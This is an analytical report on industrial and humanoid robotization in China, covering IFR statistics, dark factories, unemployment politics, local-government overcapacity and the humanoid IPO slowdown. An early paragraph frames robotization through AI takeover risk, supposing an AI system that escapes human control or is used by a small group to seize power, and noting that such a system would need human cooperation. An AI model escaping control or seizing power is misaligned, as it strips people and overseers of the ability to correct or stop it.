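# Robotization in China and its internal limits: jobs, social stability and overcapacity

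## Robots, planners and what would count as slowing down

Robotization is the spread of machines that do physical work once done by people, in factories, warehouses, vehicles and services. Most of it now happens in China, where factories installed more industrial robots in 2025 than those in all other countries combined, and about 150 companies make humanoid robots. The Chinese government has had a national robotics strategy for ten years. It also regards mass unemployment as a danger to social stability, and its planners have warned that too many firms are building near-identical humanoids. Such concerns could act as internal limits, meaning anything in China's politics or economy that slows robotization for reasons other than AI safety. People disagree about how strong these limits are and how far those outside China could count on them.

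The pace of robotization matters to people who worry about the risks of advanced AI, because AI systems run on chips, electricity and buildings that human workers make, supply and repair. While that remains true, an AI system that escaped human control, or a small group that used one to seize power, would need many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Robots able to run mines, power stations and chip plants by themselves would end that dependence. Slower robotization would prolong it, whatever the motive for slowing down. The link is loose, since a welding arm in a car plant does little by itself to make AI less dependent on people, but China installs more than half of the world's new factory robots and is the most likely place for production without people to appear at scale.

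### Three kinds of machine

Most robots at work in China are industrial robots, which are programmable arms and similar machines fixed in place on a production line that repeat one job, such as welding, sorting or loading. A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, on legs or wheels, and is designed for many tasks. Chinese policy documents class humanoids as "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls a physical body. Humanoids get most of the attention but are still rare. According to MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a 2026 study from a German institute that researches China, Chinese firms made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total. These were for training centres, laboratories and limited work in logistics and manufacturing. Annual output of industrial robots was 556,000.

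Driverless vehicles and delivery machines move goods and people on public roads or between the stations of a factory. One maker, Neolix, has a plant 300 kilometres north of Shanghai. The Jakarta Post's *China's smaller manufacturers look to catch the automation wave* (2025) describes finished vehicles there steering themselves around a test track with puddles and bridges, while workers in a closed-off room assembled the vehicles' computers and tested their cameras and chips.

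Nearly all the statistics come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body in Frankfurt. The IFR publishes one yearly volume on industrial robots and another on service and mobile robots. Its headline numbers for China include only industrial robots, so they exclude driverless delivery vans.

### How many robots China has

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release. That was 20 percent more than in 2024 and 59 percent of the world total of 603,000. The United States came second with almost 38,500. China's installations had grown only 7 percent in 2024, to 295,000, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025).

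The latest figure in the IFR's releases for robots operating in China is 2,027,000 at the end of 2024. The IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* puts that at 43.5 percent of the world's stock. The world stock has since reached 5 million, but the September 2026 release has no new number for China. Adding the 2025 installations to the 2024 stock gives about 2.38 million, which is an upper bound because factories also scrapped some old robots during the year.

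The IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, in 22nd place. The world average is 132, the United States has 307, Germany 449 and South Korea 1,220. Many commentators still repeat the IFR's earlier figure of 470, reported in Yicai Global's *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline*, which placed China behind only South Korea and Singapore. The IFR has since recalculated the figure with new employment data from China's National Bureau of Statistics.

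The revision lowered China's robot density from 470 to 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers because the estimate of the workforce grew, not because the number of robots fell. With a stock of two million robots, the old density implies roughly 43 million manufacturing workers and the new one about 122 million. The larger workforce leaves more room for robots and gives officials more jobs to worry about.

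Demand is concentrated in a few industries. Xinhua reports in *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), using IFR data, that electronics makers installed 96,400 robots in 2025, carmakers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700. Installations rose 38 percent at carmakers and 44 percent in metal and machinery. Demand elsewhere was erratic. Popa notes in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) that food and beverage makers installed 37 percent fewer robots than in 2024, after an 86 percent jump the year before, and that textile installations fell 92 percent.

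The IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year on average through 2029. Its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told the state news agency Xinhua that demand comes from industrial modernization, an ageing population and state policy (*China rising as global robotics powerhouse, industry leader says*, 2026). The federation represents robot makers among others, and its president is a vice president at one of them, Teradyne Robotics, as Popa points out. These ties are some reason to treat the forecast as optimistic, but little reason to doubt the federation's counts of past installations.

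### Lights-out factories

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant or part of one that runs with almost no workers on the floor, so the lights can stay off. The idea is older than the current AI boom. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* traces it to the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, which started a fully automated line in 2001. By 2003, Fanuc could leave its plant at Mount Fuji unsupervised for up to a month while robots built about 50 other robots a day. The German company Siemens defines a dark factory strictly, as one that requires no staff on site.

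Few Chinese plants seem to meet that definition, though there appears to be no public count. Most of the famous examples fall short of it. Chang'an, a carmaker in Chongqing, has a plant with over 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles that produces a car every 60 seconds. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plant earned the name "dark factory" because it could in theory run without human labour. At the electric-car plant of the phone maker Xiaomi, more than 700 robots work with "few workers in sight", according to VnExpress, so some people still work there.

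The label "dark factory" often applies to only one part of a larger plant. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a report by two Xinhua journalists who visited such plants, describes a machine-tool maker in Shenyang that has converted three workshops. At ten at night, driverless carts bring parts to the machines there, and robot arms load them. Before the change, one worker could tend one or two machines and had to load them by hand. The journalists also visited an ore-processing plant of the steel group Ansteel, where robots do the inspecting and sweeping. Workers there have left the floor, but production still depends on them because they run the whole process from a control room two kilometres away.

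Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports that the home appliance manufacturer TCL runs three "lights-out" factories in one industrial park in Guangzhou, with an air conditioner coming off an unmanned line every seven seconds. Its rival Gree has automated 80 percent of a 480-metre line in Zhuhai and cut the workforce there from over 70 people to 20. Gree's line is probably more typical of robotization in China, in that most of its jobs are gone but it still cannot run without the remaining 20 workers. The consultancy Roland Berger's *The lights-out factory* (2026) likewise calls the fully lights-out plant "an aspiration rather than a universal reality".

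Official counts of "smart factories" measure something different, and writers sometimes confuse the two. The government grades plants by how far they have adopted digital and automated methods. 武 and 洪 report that by September 2026 it had recognized more than 56,000 at the basic level and over 9,000 at the advanced level. ChinaTechNews' *China Now Has 1,260 5G Factories and AI Agents Running Assembly Lines* (2026) gives newer figures, from December, for the two highest grades, with more than 750 "excellence-level" and 49 "pioneer-level" plants. None of these grades means that a plant runs without workers.

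### Who decides what

The State Council, China's cabinet, and the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping set the direction, and their broadest instrument is the five-year plan. IFR's *China makes AI powered robots core of national strategy* describes the outline of the 15th plan, for 2026 to 2030, as the main framework document for the rest of government policy. The plan lists embodied AI among the priority industries. Ministries and provinces then decide how to carry it out, and they do not all have the same powers.

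The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the top economic planning agency, steers investment and coordinates the other ministries. It issued the public warning about crowding among humanoid makers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) runs industrial policy for robots. It has set up a committee to write standards for humanoids, and in January 2026 it issued a plan with other ministries to bring AI into manufacturing. MERICS suggests that the committee's work may drive out weaker firms.

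The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (MOHRSS) is responsible for employment policy, including training, hiring and the treatment of dismissed workers, which make up much of what the 2026 employment guidelines cover. It also draws up the official list of occupations, to which it added "robotics engineering technician" in 2022, according to IFR's *China*. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) controls stock-market listings, so it can make raising money from the public easy or hard for a robot maker, but it has no say in whether a car plant buys more robot arms.

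Local governments fund robot firms and the factories that use robots, but they are also responsible for local jobs. MERICS found that some provinces and cities pay up to 30 percent of the cost of innovative automation projects or offer discounts to buyers of humanoids. When a factory sheds workers, the city that helped pay for its robots has to find those workers something else to do or deal with their anger.

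No single body, therefore, can directly slow the adoption of robots. The decision to buy one is mostly up to the factory's owner, who compares its price with wages. Officials can change that comparison through subsidies, credit, standards and the cost of dismissing workers. Measures aimed at robot makers or the stock market affect the owner's decision only indirectly.

### The AI Plus targets

The State Council (2025) released AI Plus, the official programme for spreading AI through the economy and society, on 26 August 2025. It has two numerical targets, which commentators often misreport: the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" is to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The 2035 goal of a fully "intelligent" economy and society has no numerical target.

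The targets cover smart devices and intelligent agents, which are software that carries out tasks for a user. The document's list of smart devices includes intelligent robots alongside connected vehicles, AI phones and computers, smart home devices and wearables. It sets no separate target for robots, for the share of factories that use AI or for the share of work that machines do. It also does not define what the percentages are a share of. On a loose reading, China could reach 90 percent through phones and office software without installing any more industrial robots. MERICS mentions two separate programmes, "Robot+" and "AI + Manufacturing", that aim among other things to double the number of robots per manufacturing worker.

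AI Plus also covers jobs. The State Council asks officials to promote intelligent agents in posts that are dangerous or hard to fill, use AI to assess risks to employment, and guide innovation toward fields that create many jobs. The advice covers where to automate first but sets no limit on how much to automate.

### What "slowing" means

Here, a limit slows robotization if fewer robots are at work than there would have been without it. This slowing can be hard to observe, because the number of robots may still rise every year.

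The IFR forecasts growth of 5 to 10 percent a year, which from a base of 354,000 installations would mean roughly 1.6 to 1.8 million new robots from 2026 to 2029. If installations instead stayed at 354,000 a year, China would add about 1.4 million. The stock would still grow and the press would not report a retreat, but factories would have installed roughly 190,000 to 390,000 fewer robots than the forecast implies. A drop in growth from 20 percent to 8 percent would look like a slowdown but would fit the IFR's forecast. The cause of a slowdown also matters. If clumsy hands keep humanoids out of factories, that is a limit of the technology, and it will last only until engineers solve it.

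Three other things are easy to mistake for slowing. One is a fall in the number of robot companies, since the survivors may build more machines than all the companies did before. Another is a fall in robot makers' share prices, which hurts investors and may even make robots cheaper for the factories that buy them. The third is cautious speeches by officials, which have no effect until someone changes a subsidy, a loan or a rule. Chinese robot makers can lose ground even as the number of robots at work grows. In a mild example from 2025, their share of the home market slipped from 57 to 55 percent because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster, while installations set a record.

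Observers disagree about whether robotization in China will slow. Some expect the Party to restrain it for fear of unemployment. Others think it will run short of money because of a burst investment bubble and overcapacity, the ability to produce far more than buyers will take at a price that covers costs. Still others expect Beijing to keep automating and to use its rules on jobs and competition only to influence where and how.

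## The case that fear of unemployment will slow robotization

Ruby Scanlon, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Political Limits of China’s AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) that the Party's fear of unrest may leave China less able to carry out disruptive automation than outsiders think. People outside China often assume that its government can automate as fast as it likes because workers who lose their jobs to machines cannot vote it out. Scanlon writes about AI in general, including office software, but her argument applies to robots too.

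### Why layoffs worry a one-party state

Scanlon starts from the idea of "performance legitimacy", which means that people put up with one party ruling alone as long as it keeps making them better off. Voters who lose their jobs in a democracy can blame the governing party and vote it out, but China has only one party to blame, so mass unemployment would damage the legitimacy of the whole system.

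Unemployed people may also protest, strike or campaign online. The central leadership expects local officials to keep order, so a mayor whose taxi drivers are petitioning against driverless cars has a personal reason to take their side. Refusing permits for more driverless cars is much quicker than finding the drivers new jobs, which could take years. If many cities refused permits, or ministries in Beijing told them to, machines would spread more slowly even though national policy still favoured them.

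Scanlon argues that officials listen to complaints, citing a field experiment in which Chinese local governments answered 36 percent of queries and American ones only 22 percent. The experiment is weak support for her argument. Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023), in *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States*, wrote to the mayor's office in over 6,000 cities to ask for information about starting a business, not to complain. An official who wants more local investment has reason to answer such a letter whether or not he fears a protest. German cities also answered as often as Chinese ones, so the response rate is not evidence that Chinese officials especially fear unrest.

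Better evidence comes from *Constituency Service Under Nondemocratic Rule*, which analyses replies to more than 1,200 realistic appeals sent to the "Mayor's Mailbox", a channel for contacting Chinese city leaders. Chinese offices were about as responsive as similar ones in democracies. The two main predictors of how well a city's service worked were economic modernization and the intensity of local social conflict. The link with conflict supports the idea that unrest makes officials attentive, though they give up much less by answering a letter than by turning away a company that wants to run driverless cars.

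Scanlon describes two cases, neither involving a factory, in which officials seem to have gone further. In 2024 the authorities froze new approvals for Baidu's robotaxis for several months after taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned against them. An industry representative also told her that Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, had limited its delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect couriers. That claim comes from one unnamed person, and even if it is true, Chan and Fu (2026) reported in August, in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, that food-delivery robots were gaining ground across the country.

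### The job market

China's overall unemployment figures would alarm few governments. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) reports an urban rate of 5.1 percent in October. The rate averaged 5.2 percent over the first ten months of the year, the same as in 2025 and below the official target of around 5.5 percent. Among people aged 30 to 59, who make up most of the workforce, it had been 3.9 percent for four months.

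Unemployment is much higher among young people. For those aged 16 to 24 who are not students, it reached 18.9 percent in August 2025 and was still 16.9 percent in March 2026, the latest figure Scanlon had. It fell to 15.6 percent in May, according to China Daily's *Pro-hiring policies yield jobs* (2026), and to 14.9 percent in June. *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reported a rise to 17.9 percent in July and 18.9 percent in August, which equalled the record. By October the rate had fallen to 17.2 percent, according to 东方财富网's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

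Much of this movement is seasonal. Youth unemployment usually reaches its low in June and jumps when graduates start looking for work, and the education ministry expected a record 12.7 million graduates in 2026. But June's 14.9 percent was already the highest June figure under the current method, as *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026) points out. Zhaopeng Xing, an economist at the bank ANZ, told the same outlet that weak domestic demand and the adoption of AI were both to blame.

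The "record" goes back less than three years. Stephen G. recounts in *China on AI Job Loss* that youth unemployment hit 21.3 percent in mid-2023, after which the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure. Some months later it began publishing a new figure that excludes students, which it says better describes young people who have entered the workforce. Many Chinese people believe the true rate is much higher.

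Neither version counts people who have given up looking for work. The survey also treats anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the past week as employed, as the labour economist Cai Fang notes in the 2024 essay *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* A factory worker who loses her job and starts delivering meals may therefore never be counted as unemployed.

More than 200 million people in China now do gig work of this kind. Caixin Global's *China must look beyond AI to fix its deep macroeconomic flaws* (2026) describes it as a buffer for people displaced by AI, but one that is already saturated and is losing work to robots and driverless vehicles. This is probably the best reason to expect more resistance than there has been so far. A welder who loses his job can become a courier, but if a machine then takes over his delivery route, it is hard to say what work he would find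 next.

It is less clear how much people fear machines in particular. Scanlon cites a 2025 central bank survey in which sentiment about jobs fell to a record low, but she concedes that the cause is uncertain, and a long property slump could have had the same effect. Chan and Fu interviewed a Beijing programmer who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon do the coding. They also quote Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum, who sees far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere. Scanlon gives no count of protests over automation, so her link between fear and unrest depends mostly on the example of the Wuhan taxi drivers.

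Fear of unemployment could influence Beijing even if no one protests. Chan and Fu report that people who worry about losing their jobs spend less, and the government is trying to get households to spend more.

A larger problem for this argument is that unemployment is highest among people whom factory robots seldom replace. According to 滕 (2026), in *国家统计局：8月全国城镇不包含在校生16-24岁劳动力失业率18.9%*, the statistics bureau's spokesman, Fu Linghui, said in September that new graduates accounted for the August rise and that manufacturing employment was broadly stable, although some industries had shed jobs. Graduate unemployment might make officials wary of AI that does junior office work, but it gives them little reason to stop a carmaker from buying welding robots.

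### Cai Fang on why firms automate

Cai is a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a post with the rank of vice minister, and probably China's best-known labour economist. His paper *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Create More and Better Jobs* (2025) explains why Beijing cannot rely on the market to halt automation when jobs run short.

According to a standard economic theory, firms develop and buy technology that saves whatever is scarce and expensive. China's use of robots has fitted this theory so far. Cai notes that employers began to run short of migrant workers in 2004 and that the working-age population peaked in 2013. Average real wages rose by 128 percent between 2006 and 2021, compared with 57 percent worldwide. If scarcity were the only cause, layoffs would curb automation by pushing wages down until people were cheaper than machines again. Cai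 thinks that AI weakens this effect, because it could make replacing people so cheap that firms keep doing it out of habit, even when workers are plentiful.

Cai argues that new jobs may be fewer than the jobs destroyed and may come later. In the 2024 essay he added that the people who get the new jobs are usually not the ones who lost the old ones, and may not belong to the same generation. So even if new jobs eventually replace all those lost, there could be years of high unemployment first, and a government that fears unrest has to get through those years.

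Cai denies that raising labour productivity, or output per worker, requires fewer workers. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 air conditioners a day with 100 workers, or ten per worker. It can reach twenty per worker by dismissing 50 people, or by keeping all 100 and making 2,000 air conditioners. Cai prefers the second way and suggests achieving it through better products, smoother supply chains and improved processes. But the factory would have to sell the extra air conditioners, and demand in China is weak. Cai also argues that productivity should not be the only purpose of AI, which could also improve care for the elderly, education and the environment.

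Firms will not choose this path on their own, because cutting labour costs raises their profits. Cai therefore wants the state to change their incentives. He thinks it should favour workers over employers instead of staying neutral, because workers are the weaker side. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing what position they would have in it. People who might turn out to be displaced workers would want rules that protect such workers. The rules Cai proposes include human control over decisions about mass layoffs, a duty on firms to retrain staff and regular monitoring of job losses.

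Cai's most unusual idea is that the state should provide more of what workers need, so that employers could pay them less without making them poorer and would have less reason to buy robots. He compares 118 countries and finds that as incomes rise, government spending's share of the economy grows and household consumption's share falls. Even if correct, this finding does not show that firms automate less in countries with generous public services. Germany has a large welfare state and more than twice as many robots per manufacturing worker as China.

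Cai's paper says that people should not try to obstruct the technology's development. In a June 2026 newspaper article, translated in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026), he calls the combination of AI with robots the next "unstoppable" wave and expects it to displace many manual workers. But he also counts embodied AI among the promising ways to create jobs, because robots that add to a worker's strength or senses could let disadvantaged people do more kinds of work.

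### What advisers urge and what the leadership has adopted

Most of Cai's proposals from 2026 are about supporting people after machines take their jobs. In the introduction to his latest book, translated as *Cai Fang* (2026), he writes that AI first replaces less skilled workers while creating jobs for more skilled ones, and that later AI and robots tend to replace everyone. He recommends more social spending and wants China to explore a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. He would also subsidize work that people value but whose productivity hardly grows, such as the performing arts, and keep bookshops open partly for their nostalgic value.

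The June article is more cautious. It appeared on the front page of *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Cai treats basic income only as a reference point for raising China's existing minimum living allowance. He suggests moving from minimum wages toward living wages and giving all old people a basic pension that does not depend on contributions. He also calls for laws, incentives and penalties to steer firms toward AI that creates jobs.

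Other proposals would affect the decision to automate more directly. Stephen G. describes several from the 2025 meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body. Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the AI company iFlytek and a member of the legislature, proposed special unemployment insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI. The insurance alone would not slow automation, but Liu also asked for a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs, which would delay the savings from a new machine. He also proposed a warning system in which heavy users of AI would report the jobs they replace.

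Lü Guoquan, a senior official of the state-run trade union federation, went further and proposed limits on automation, citing practices in Spain, South Korea and Japan. Firms would not be allowed to replace more than 30 percent of the workers in a single position. They would also have to spend part of their savings from automation on training and pay an extra tax of 0.5 to 3 percent toward unemployment benefits.

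In November 2025, *Study Times* had already discussed legislation on job losses from AI. According to Stephen G., it said that China's laws needed to catch up and that industry should "scientifically adjust the level of automation" to keep employment stable. This is about as close as the official press has come to proposing to slow the adoption of factory robots, because it treats the level of automation as something policy can set. But an article in a Party newspaper does not bind any ministry or factory.

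Some economists would share out the remaining work rather than slow automation. 白, 朱 and 罗 (2026), in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, argue that AI threatens jobs more than earlier automation did because it can learn by itself, and they propose planned cuts in statutory working hours.

The leadership has adopted much less than its advisers propose. AI Plus contains only general advice on protecting jobs. In January 2026 the labour ministry, MOHRSS, promised a policy document on AI and employment with support for key industries (Geopolitechs, *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, 2026). A five-year plan released in July aims to help 25 million unemployed urban workers find new jobs, according to Xinhua. Officials also have a new slogan that whoever manages industry must also manage employment (quoted in 张, *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了*, 2026). Courts have ruled in favour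 of several workers whom firms replaced with AI. None of these measures taxes robots or caps their number.

Not all official experts share Cai's worries. Mo Rong, the head of a state academy for labour research, wrote in the Party's flagship journal *Qiushi* in November 2025 that AI displaces only a limited number of jobs. According to 环球网's summary of the article (2025), driverless vehicles create new occupations, such as safety operator and data labeller. The Party is letting both sides publish in its own press, which suggests that it has not decided how serious the problem is.

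### Welfare instead of a brake

A government that fears unemployment can still let factories automate, and then pay, retrain or re-employ the people who lose their jobs. Most of Cai's proposals take this approach. In *人工智能越来越强，咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗？*, a commentary on the labour ministry's announcement, 邱 (2026) also recommends it, arguing that technological change is unstoppable, so workers should learn new skills and the state should provide training and a safety net.

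China has used this method before. Stephen G. recalls that between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to support an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, or about 77,000 yuan per worker. Local governments were supposed to contribute similar sums. In Wuhai, a mining city in Inner Mongolia, the money paid for early retirement and severance, and there were no reports of petitions.

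Those who expect fear of unemployment to slow robotization can reply that China may no longer be able to afford such payments. Local governments are deep in debt, and some have trouble paying their own staff. Stephen G. repeats a saying that civil servants were once promised at least six months' wages a year and are now promised at least three. If the state cannot compensate displaced workers, it can still make firms bear the cost through levies on automation or limits on dismissals, both of which would make replacing people more expensive. A shortage of public money therefore makes the state more likely to slow robotization, but it also makes local officials more eager for the investment and tax revenue that a highly automated factory brings in.

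Some welfare measures might even speed up automation. Cai's living wage would make low-paid workers more expensive to employ. That would give firms another reason to buy robots and would work against his plan to make labour cheaper.

### When the brake would fall on machines

The argument that fear of unemployment will slow robotization depends on people blaming machines for their troubles. A taxi driver who sees driverless cars picking up passengers can easily do so, but it is harder for a graduate who gets no reply to an application, because weak demand, the property slump and the record number of graduates are equally plausible causes.

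For fear of unemployment to slow robotization, job losses must also be sudden enough for people to resist them together. A factory can avoid sudden losses by letting contracts expire and not replacing workers who retire. China's ageing makes that easier every year. Chan and Fu cite projections that the country will have fewer than two working-age adults for each retired person by 2050, so many robots could take over jobs without anyone being dismissed.

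Finally, for fear of unemployment to slow robotization, officials would have to restrain robot purchases as well as layoffs. So far, the government is mainly encouraging companies to hold off on layoffs, according to *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star. A company can comply and still buy robots, for example by moving its workers to other tasks. A new plant that never hired many people has few to lay off. Strict limits on layoffs might even persuade some owners to build such plants, since each person they hire becomes harder to replace later.

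Driverless taxis and delivery vehicles come closest to meeting all of these conditions. They compete in plain sight with many people who know one another and have few other job options, and they need official permission to use the road. Chip plants and power stations are at the other extreme, because they employ few people and passers-by can see little of the work. But they are among the places where replacing the last workers would do most to end AI's dependence on people.

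## The case that overcapacity and a bubble will slow it

Robotization could also slow if robot makers run short of money. Some Chinese investors, officials and robot makers think too many firms are making near-identical machines for too few customers, with funding that will not last. One of them is Wang Huadong of the venture firm Matrix Partners China, who led an early investment in Unitree, China's best-known humanoid maker. 华尔街见闻's *具身机器人，凛冬将至* (2026) recounts an interview in which he said the size of robot start-ups' first funding rounds was unprecedented in Chinese business history, even at the height of the mobile internet boom. He thought the robot boom would probably peak when the leading firms went public together.

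A bubble and overcapacity are different problems. In a bubble, investors pay more for robot companies than their earnings justify, and when it bursts the companies lose access to funding. With overcapacity, the companies lack buyers for all the robots they can make. A product manager at the robot business of the carmaker XPeng raised this second problem before he resigned, asking where anyone would put 10,000 robots.

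Most of these warnings are about companies and investments, not how many robots will be in use. They are also far more about humanoids and other embodied AI than about the welding arms common in Chinese car plants.

### The planners' warnings

The NDRC, China's top planning agency, gave its first warning about humanoids on 27 November 2025. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, told a press conference that China had more than 150 humanoid makers and that the number was growing. More than half were start-ups or had come from other industries. Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025) reports that she warned of a glut of near-identical products and less room for research. She also said that humanoid technology, business models and uses had not fully matured.

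Li said that every new industry has to balance fast growth against the risk of a bubble, but she did not say that one had formed. 环球网's *国家发展改革委:建立健全具身智能行业准入和退出机制* (2025), a fuller account in Chinese, adds that she thought the arrival of so many newcomers was good for innovation. She promised rules on how companies enter and leave the industry but announced no limit on their number. At the same press conference, she listed measures to support the industry. The next day, shares in UBTech, one of the largest humanoid makers, rose by more than 4 percent. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) points out that UBTech could benefit if smaller rivals disappeared.

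Li gave the second warning on 28 August 2026, nine days after Unitree went public, this time urging the whole robot industry to avoid blind imitation and a rush to join in. Yicai Global's *China’s Top Economic Planner Urges Robot Makers to Avoid Herd Mentality* (2026) reports that she also wanted development to fit local conditions and build on local resources and industrial strengths. That advice is at least as relevant to city governments as to companies. Fortune (2025) reported that an NDRC official had said almost the same about AI in general a year earlier, a month after Xi Jinping cautioned against excessive local investment in it.

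The earlier warnings do not seem to have discouraged investors. Robot companies raised 124.5 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to 东方财富网's *一边破产一边排队IPO 机器人赛道迎来资本泡沫清算？* (2026).

### How cities create duplicates

The central government warns against crowding but also calls embodied AI a national priority. A city that holds back because there are already enough robot makers elsewhere gives up jobs, tax revenue and political credit, while other cities keep backing theirs. Each city therefore has a good reason to want its own robot industry, even if the country ends up with too many robot makers.

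Robot makers appeal to local officials partly because each one can attract suppliers of many kinds of parts. In 虎嗅网's *具身智能还在等突破，VC已经换赛道了* (2026), a venture firm employee says that local governments were eager to set up robot funds and that investment firms received many such proposals around the start of 2026. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Suzhou each created a fund of several billion to about 10 billion yuan. In the first quarter of 2026, state-owned investment platforms, industrial companies and local government funds were the main investors in embodied AI.

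Hangzhou, where Unitree is based, has more than 700 robot-related companies. It also has the country's first local law on embodied AI robots, according to *双企冲刺IPO 杭州打造具身智能千亿集群* (黄 and 李, 2026). Leo Wang, a venture capitalist at Qianchuang Capital, calls the boom "campaign-style innovation", a Chinese phrase for companies and capital rushing into a field that policy favours. He told Reuters that even makers of industrial robots were turning to humanoids.

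Cities are customers as well as investors. Many support joint ventures with robot makers and data-collection centres, where robots practise tasks to produce training data. *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026), a Reuters report in *The Straits Times*, quotes an unnamed person close to robot investors who says local governments could provide 80 to 90 percent of the initial money for such ventures.

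Suppose a city and a robot maker set up a venture with 100 million yuan, 85 million of it from the city, and the venture spends 60 million on the maker's robots. The maker now has 60 million yuan of sales, although it put in only 15 million and no factory owner or shopkeeper has decided that the robots are worth their price. It can show investors that its business is growing, and the city can report that it has a robot industry.

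Some of this spending meets a real need, because robot software is short of training data. But a centre with enough robots may not order more the next year. Reuters' source estimated that some robot companies would lose 60 to 70 percent of their value if investors ignored revenue from data-collection centres. That is one person's guess, but others in the industry have similar doubts.

In September, Shao Tianlan, the head of Mech-Mind Robotics, accused some highly valued embodied-AI companies of relying on data-collection centres and deals with related parties for revenue. Mech-Mind sells vision and control systems for industrial robots and had just gone public in Hong Kong, so Shao competes with those companies for investors' money. 华尔街见闻 repeats a claim from the magazine *Caijing* that one data-collection company took part in deals in which the buyer and seller signed a contract but no goods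 changed hands. It adds that such claims still need checking case by case.

### Unitree goes public

The boom reached the public on 19 August 2026, when Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai. The stock exchange had accepted its application on 20 March, and less than three months later Unitree was ready to register the offering. It sold its shares at 150.80 yuan each. On the first day of trading they opened at 1,100 yuan, which valued the company at about 445 billion yuan, and closed at 845 yuan.

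Even the issue price was 219 times Unitree's annual earnings per share, compared with an industry average of about 39. People who bought at the opening price paid about 1,600 times those earnings, and the shares never rose above that price in the following weeks. *人形机器人IPO审核收紧？* (黄, 2026) reports that they closed at 470 yuan on 14 September, 57 percent below the peak.

The fall hurt people who had bought on the first day, but it did not reduce the money Unitree raised, because the company had already sold its shares at 150.80 yuan. At 470 yuan, investors who had bought at the issue price still had about three times their money. The fall did hurt other robot makers, which had hoped to sell shares while investors were still enthusiastic.

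### The listing freeze

On 9 September, The Information's *China Curbs Humanoid IPOs After Unitree’s Volatile Debut* first reported that regulators were making it harder for humanoid makers to go public. Its unnamed sources said that the CSRC, the securities regulator, had given some banks and investment firms window guidance (informal and usually unpublished instructions). To win approval, a company would have to show that it could earn recurring revenue and that it had either a path to smaller losses or a real innovation. Reuters could not verify the report at the time, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid IPOs after Unitree’s volatile debut* (2026).

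Twelve days later Reuters cited its own sources, also unnamed. One said that humanoid listings were effectively frozen for the time being. Another said there was no formal ban and described a slowdown limited to this sector. The CSRC did not respond to Reuters' questions, so the evidence for a freeze is weaker than the evidence for the NDRC's warnings, which a spokeswoman gave in public.

Chinese bankers described something milder. A leading brokerage told 财联社's *机器人IPO门槛收紧？* (2026) that its bankers had not received the message as window guidance, and that the main aim was to make banks check companies more carefully before they apply to list. One banker told 黄 that the standard had not changed at all. Another said that the stricter checks applied to all loss-making companies. If he is right, humanoid makers are affected mainly because so many of them lose money, and those that become profitable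 could go public without a policy change.

Later events suggest the slowdown is real, whatever form the instructions took. On 21 September the Shanghai exchange ended its review of 环动科技, a maker of precision gears for robot joints, after the company and its bank withdrew the application. AgiBot, one of Unitree's main rivals, confirmed in July that it was preparing to list in Hong Kong. In October 虎嗅网's *IPO遇冷？* (2026) reported, citing an industry source, that AgiBot had given up on listing there in 2026. AgiBot has not confirmed this.

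Other companies are still trying to list. Deep Robotics updated its prospectus in late September. 财联社's *机器人IPO门槛提高，具身智能一级市场预期变了* (2026) mentions market reports that the humanoid maker 松延动力 had filed confidentially in Hong Kong and might list as early as 2027. The start-up 深朴智能 is instead leading a group of investors that plans to take over a troubled listed company for about 810 million yuan. About 50 robot companies had entered the listing process by July, and Liang Dongjian, an investor quoted by 东方财富网, expects 15 to 20 of them to succeed.

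The guidance could matter most through its effect on cities. Robot makers value sales to city-backed data centres partly because those sales help them qualify for a listing. *IPO遇冷？* cites a lawyer and a banker as saying that regulators would look harder at the quality of a company's business, and warns that companies will have to show real demand and fair prices for purchases that investors or local funds arranged. If regulators stop counting such sales, cities and companies will have less reason to arrange them, which would do more to reduce duplication than another NDRC speech.

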